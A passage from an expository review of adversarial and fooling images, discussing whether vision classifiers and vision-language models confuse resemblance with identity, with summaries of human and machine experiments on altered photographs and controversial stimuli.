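The extra label worked well in one of the nine cases, static images made against ResNet-50. For the almost blank images, the search had three times as many attempts after retraining, so the label may have slowed the search but didn't stop it.

AlexNet's confidence in new patterns fell far less than it had in Nguyen and colleagues' study. One reason may be that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network. That layer could use only features the network already had, and these weren't enough to reject fooling images reliably. The test was severe because each search looked specifically for images that would escape the new label. A network might reject most odd pictures and still fail against a search that continues until it finds an exception.

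The alternative to an extra label is a separate check for unfamiliar pictures. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested such checks on photographs altered so heavily that people could no longer identify them, while a classifier kept its original label with almost complete confidence. Five people saw some of the pictures and could answer "cannot tell". They identified 88% of the lightly altered pictures but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The sample is tiny, but chance can't easily explain so large a drop.

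Checks based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of the altered pictures, and neither did Liu and colleagues' score, which is based on the overall level of the classifier's raw outputs. Another check, which compared the network's internal values with those for ordinary photographs, flagged all the altered pictures. So the network contained evidence that the pictures were strange that did not show up in its final scores. When Borji made new pictures with that check in mind, it flagged none of them. Internal evidence that is clear in ordinary use may therefore be easy to hide.

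However, a check for unfamiliar pictures is not a check for lookalikes. An ordinary photograph of a toy duck may be quite similar to the photographs a network was trained on, and a screen of noise may be very different from them without resembling anything. Such a check could stop a classifier from naming a golden blob, but it would not show that the blob looks like a bagel.

### Newer vision-language models

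Recent vision-language models can answer separate questions about how something appears and what it is. Researchers have mostly tested this with illusions and reflections, not with fooling images. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed models ordinary pictures that resembled famous illusions, such as a plain duck or two circles that really were different sizes. Many models reported an illusion where there was none. They may have matched the picture to a well-known example and repeated what people usually say about it. If so, even a correct answer about a real illusion would be poor evidence of what a model sees.

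*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) uses fake illusions as a control. It prompts models first for the features a figure actually has, then for how it appears "subjectively to you". The same control would be useful for lookalikes. A model could have learned from captions that clouds often look like animals, and testing it on a real animal photographed against the sky would show whether it was relying on that association.

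*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including several of the newest, on photographs with mirrors and glass. In one picture, five cats are visible but only four are real, because one also appears in a reflection. The questions ask how many cats are visible, how many are real, how many are reflections and how many appear both directly and in a mirror. Five people answered every question correctly in about 96% of these sets of questions. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so in 13%, and GPT-6 Astra in 3%.

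Those scores may understate how well the models separate appearance from reality, because a single miscount fails a whole set. Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by an average of 2.7 even when it only had to count what was visible, compared with 0.04 for people. But its errors relative to the size of the count rose by about a third when it had to count actual objects, and rose further when it had to match objects with their reflections. Higher-resolution images only slightly improved how often the models got whole sets right, but asking the related questions together improved it markedly. The models could apparently work out more about the scene than they used when answering each question alone.

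A cat's reflection in a mirror shows a real cat, so it isn't a lookalike. A model could score perfectly on these photographs and still mistake a ceramic cat for a live one, or it could fail only because it counts badly. Cohen and colleagues used toys and statues, which are closer to the clouds and rubber ducks that Zhou and Firestone had in mind, but they tested them on CLIP, which cannot generate text to answer a question.

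## Whether the distinction explains misread photographs

The altered panda photograph that a classifier labelled a gibbon is harder to explain than a golden blob, because the correct label was available. Nobody can point to anything gibbon-like in the photograph, as they could point to the outline of a cloud that looks like a dog. Letting the classifier answer "this only looks like a gibbon" would not have fixed the error, because that answer would also have been wrong.

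### Whether human eyes are too coarse

Zhou and Firestone reply that people may miss the change because of their eyesight rather than how they categorise objects. A classifier receives the exact numbers in an image, while a person sees the image on a screen, through eyes with limited sharpness and contrast sensitivity. In many such images, the alteration is too small to change any pixel that a monitor displays. People and the classifier have then effectively looked at different pictures, so we can learn little from their answers about whether they share an idea of what gibbons look like. Zhou and Firestone add that these alterations are also the most fragile, since slightly turning or resizing the picture usually restores the original label.

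Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that acuity is the main explanation. The first is that a single program produced both fooling images that people could partly decipher and others that they could not, and the researchers see no reason why a network would rely on invisible details only in the second group. The second is that many attacks change things that anyone can see. A classifier may mislabel a picture with altered colours or an object turned to an unusual angle, and poor eyesight can't explain why people don't make the same mistakes.

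Both points are sound, but they concern other kinds of image. They show that acuity can't explain every disagreement between people and classifiers, but Zhou and Firestone did not claim that it could. For the panda, the reply is probably right about why people don't notice the alteration, but it doesn't explain why such a small change outweighed everything in the photograph that looks like a panda. The classifier received all the visible evidence that people did, along with the faint pattern.

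### Features that predict a label but are easily disturbed

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the faint pattern carries real information. Training rewards a network for correct labels however it reaches them, so a barely visible texture is as good a clue as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well. Dujmović and colleagues mention an extreme case in which other researchers added one telltale pixel per category to a set of training pictures. The networks learned to sort the pictures by that pixel and ignored everything else.

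The proposal depends on a definition. Suppose there are two kinds of picture, with label $y = +1$ for pandas and $y = -1$ for gibbons. A *feature* is any rule $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero and its standard deviation is one. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is *robust* if this remains true after an opponent makes the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, such as all changes too small to notice:

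$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

An invented example shows how a useful feature can fail the test. Suppose large black-and-white patches score 0.8 on a typical panda, and the worst permitted change lowers this to 0.7. A faint texture scores 0.5, but the same change lowers its score to −1.5. A classifier that adds the two scores gets a total of 1.3 for the original photograph and labels it a panda. It gets −0.8 for the altered photograph and labels it a gibbon, although the patches have hardly changed.

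Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, just enough that a standard classifier called it a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole collection, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs. In one version they picked the new labels at random, and in another they gave all pictures of one kind the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. The table gives the share of unaltered test photographs that the new networks labelled correctly.

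| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (ten kinds) | Restricted ImageNet (nine kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a consistent wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained only on "cat" pictures that people would call something else could still label real cats correctly. The results with consistent wrong labels are the best evidence, because the visible features in that training set point to the wrong answer, and a network that learned them would do worse than chance on ordinary pictures. With random labels, the alterations may add a little of what people can see, which could explain a small part of the success.

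Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial images may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular trained network rather than responses to a pattern in the data. So the experiment shows that fragile features can mislead a classifier, but not that they cause every such error.

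If the proposal is right about the panda, the altered picture shares a feature with photographs of gibbons, but one that people can't see. Counting this as "looking like" a gibbon would turn Zhou and Firestone's explanation into the rival one, that classifiers and people respond to different features.

### Real patterns or artefacts

An image feature can predict the label "gibbon" without being a feature of gibbons. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by the camera used. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment, so invisible traces of the camera would predict the label well even though they have nothing to do with the animals.

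In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out *artefacts*, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the way a system processes its input. The results of Ilyas and colleagues show that fragile features are often more than noise, since noise in the training pictures would not help with new ones, but these features could still be artefacts. A lens flare, for example, reveals where the light is coming from, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light, and nothing in the scene has that shape. Buckner also describes having visual migraines during a stay in Germany, but only when cycling through one forest where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged pattern was a perfect sign of the forest even though it was not part of the scene.

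However, people's inability to see a feature doesn't make it an artefact. Some birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Fragile features could likewise be real but invisible to us. Whether something counts as an artefact may also depend on the purpose, because a flare that ruins one photograph may be what a film director wants.

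Buckner suggests tracing where different kinds of features come from, checking whether very different methods find the same ones, and testing whether they help people control the thing itself. There is some evidence on the second suggestion. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to mislead another network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the other network's adversarial images, so different designs pick up some of the same features. But they all learned from the same collection of photographs, so the features they share could as easily be traces of the camera as real properties of the animals.

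Zhou and Firestone contrasted what a thing looks like with what it looks to be. Buckner also restates their suggestion as a failure to tell what a thing looks like from what it really is, but neither version fits the panda.

### How far altered photographs sway people

If people share some of a classifier's fragile features, an alteration large enough to see might influence them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. People could see the changes, which were as large as 32 steps on a scale of 255, but given enough time they would generally still name the original object.

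Participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". An alteration might cause errors just by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also added the same alterations upside down. These flipped versions were equally strong but hardly ever misled the two test networks.

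People made more errors when the alterations were the right way up. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants.

Elsayed and colleagues also included pictures for which both labels were wrong. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". More than half the time, they chose the label that the alteration favoured, whether the choices were pets, spiders and snakes, or vegetables. The bias was reliable when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly, so it probably didn't come from reasoning.

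The aeroplane pictures tested resemblance, because a person can choose "dog" without thinking that the aeroplane is one. The errors on cats and dogs are harder to classify. People may have briefly mistaken a cat for a dog, or the cat may have looked like both and they guessed. The time limit may also matter less than it seems. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the alterations and 8.9% with flipped alterations, though they suspect that such large alterations hid some of the features that distinguish the animals.

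### Which omelette is more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 steps out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and picked the one that was more like, for example, a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- In one, both pictures showed a cat, and the researchers had altered one to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it.
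- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had an alteration towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that alteration.
- In the last, one version had an alteration towards one wrong label and the other towards a different wrong label. Participants might have to say which of two omelettes was more cat-like.

People chose the picture that the networks favoured on about 54% of trials in the experiment with pictures of the named kind and about 56% in the other two experiments, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one design, sharpening a photograph of a cat could make it more cat-like, and in another, a mirrored alteration may be easier or harder to notice than the original. The omelette design avoids both problems, because people chose differently from the same pair of pictures when the question changed from one label to the other.

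The effect is real but tiny. With the smallest alterations, people in the last experiment agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to make the pictures agreed on 85.3%. Assuming each either detected the difference or guessed, people detected it on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

This is also the clearest measurement of "looking like" in any of these experiments, because people only had to compare how cat-like the pictures were and could do so without believing that an omelette was a cat. When people classified single pictures, they made few errors even with the largest of these alterations, so a picture can become very slightly more like a cat to people without looking to be one. To that extent, Zhou and Firestone's distinction applies to altered photographs. But the resemblance that people detect is too faint to explain why a classifier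 prefers "cat" to the correct label, unless the classifier gives it far more weight than people do.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared pictures altered using a convolutional network with pictures altered using a transformer. People more often judged the transformer's pictures to be like the target, and its alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. People may therefore be responding partly to slight changes in visible shape rather than to an unfamiliar texture.

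### Alterations made with robust classifiers

Researchers get much larger effects when they design the alterations with a robust classifier, which is trained on perturbed images so that small changes seldom alter the label it gives. This training discourages the classifier from using fragile features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, changing its label should then require changing features that people use.

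Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each. Participants chose which of nine kinds of animal, including the original, best described each photograph. The researchers limited the size of each alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the picture. At their main limit of 30, an evenly spread alteration would change each number by about 20 steps out of 255. That is far more than the panda's alteration, but typical pairs of ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart on the same measure.

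At this limit, alterations meant only to remove the original label led people to choose another animal about 90% of the time. When the alterations were aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against 11% expected by chance. Alterations of the same size made with a standard classifier had no such effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. Showing the pictures for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original label, so the effect doesn't depend on brief viewing.

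This is better evidence of a shared response than Zhou and Firestone's experiment with corner patches, because people could still choose the original animal and often did not. But they could not answer "none of these", so someone who chose "cat" may have thought the picture showed a cat, or only that it looked more like a cat than like anything else on the list. One result suggests that resemblance was sometimes enough. When the pictures started as plain noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, even though many of those pictures were not convincing examples of it.

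It is also unclear whether anyone misread these photographs. If an alteration adds enough cat features to a photograph of a dog, "cat" may be a fair description of the result. The person and the robust classifier would then agree because the picture had changed, whereas the standard classifier called the panda a gibbon without any visible change.

Later work also finds that robust networks are closer to people than standard ones are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) changed photographs while keeping a network's response much the same, then asked people to choose among 12 labels for each picture. People identified the pictures more often when they were made with a robust network than with a standard one. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a similar advantage in models that predict brain activity, using changes too small for people to notice. How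 real brain areas respond to such changes is unknown.

### Images that split two classifiers

A picture on which two classifiers confidently disagree is a more demanding test, because no person can agree with both. Golan and colleagues call such pictures *controversial stimuli*. They made them by adjusting random noise until, for example, one network detected a 7 but no 3 and another detected a 3 but no 7.

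Their experiment with handwritten digits is especially relevant because neither the people nor the networks had to choose a label, so a forced choice can't explain the results. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each digit was present, and they could rate every digit zero. The researchers also replaced each network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for every digit, so the networks could reject all ten. Networks trained only to sort digits still detected them in images that were meaningless to people, and so did a network that had also trained on pictures without digits.

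None of the models matched people fully, but the closest ones had learned what images of each digit are like as well as how to tell the digits apart. Digits are an unusual case, though, because a shape that looks like a 7 in every respect arguably is a 7, so there is little difference between looking like a 7 and appearing to be one.

Letting people answer "none" also makes their responses easier to interpret. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports answers from 246 people about nearly 20,000 digit images, many of them near a network's boundary between two labels. The answers varied widely, but participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so disagreement about an image could mean either that it resembled several digits or that it resembled none.

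In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to robust classifiers and more realistic pictures. They paired four robust classifiers and gave each member of a pair a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each classifier strongly favoured its own target. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 combinations of labels and three pictures for each gave 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two labels, without a time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

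| What the researchers compared with a person's choice | Agreement (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images built to split them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images built to split others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 uninvolved robust classifiers, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another person, on all images | 81.3% on average |

The first row is less damning than it looks, because the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. Whichever label a person picks, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees. An individual classifier could still have scored well above 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with realistic variation, that classifier scored about 86%. In the real data, no classifier stood out. Random answers don't explain this, since the majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted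 a person's answer about 85% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the four classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. But when the researchers took the strength of each preference into account, the two convolutional classifiers showed a weak correspondence with people.

The 17 uninvolved classifiers provide a fairer comparison, because nobody had designed the images to make them disagree. On average, they agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the researchers searched for weaknesses in similar classifiers but not in individual people. The 17 also agreed with one another on only 67.2% of trials, about as often as they agreed with people, so they don't seem to share a single alternative way of classifying these images. The images that fooled ten networks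 in the same way are different, because researchers had selected them for that agreement.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Robust training keeps a classifier's answers steady near the photographs it learned from, but it doesn't determine where the boundary between lions and race cars should be in more unusual pictures. The type of robustness may also matter. Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist a limited change to each number in a picture. Gaziv and colleagues had found that such classifiers were much less effective at changing people's answers than those trained to resist a limited total change.

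The forced choice alone can't explain the gap, because people and classifiers chose between the same two labels. For each classifier, the researchers took whichever of the two labels had the higher raw score, which is the kind of equal treatment Firestone recommends. If people and classifiers were both choosing the label that a photograph more closely resembled, their choices still differed.

The difference between looking like something and looking to be something could still explain why people and classifiers label some pictures differently. Suppose a picture shows something with the body of a lion and the colours of a race car. A person might choose "lion" because the thing looks to be a lion, while a classifier adds up the shared features and chooses "race car". To test this, researchers could ask people separately which label the picture resembles more and which kind of thing it appears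 to show. If their answers about resemblance matched the classifiers' choices, the distinction would account for part of the gap. If they didn't, people and classifiers would have to be using different features or weighting them differently.
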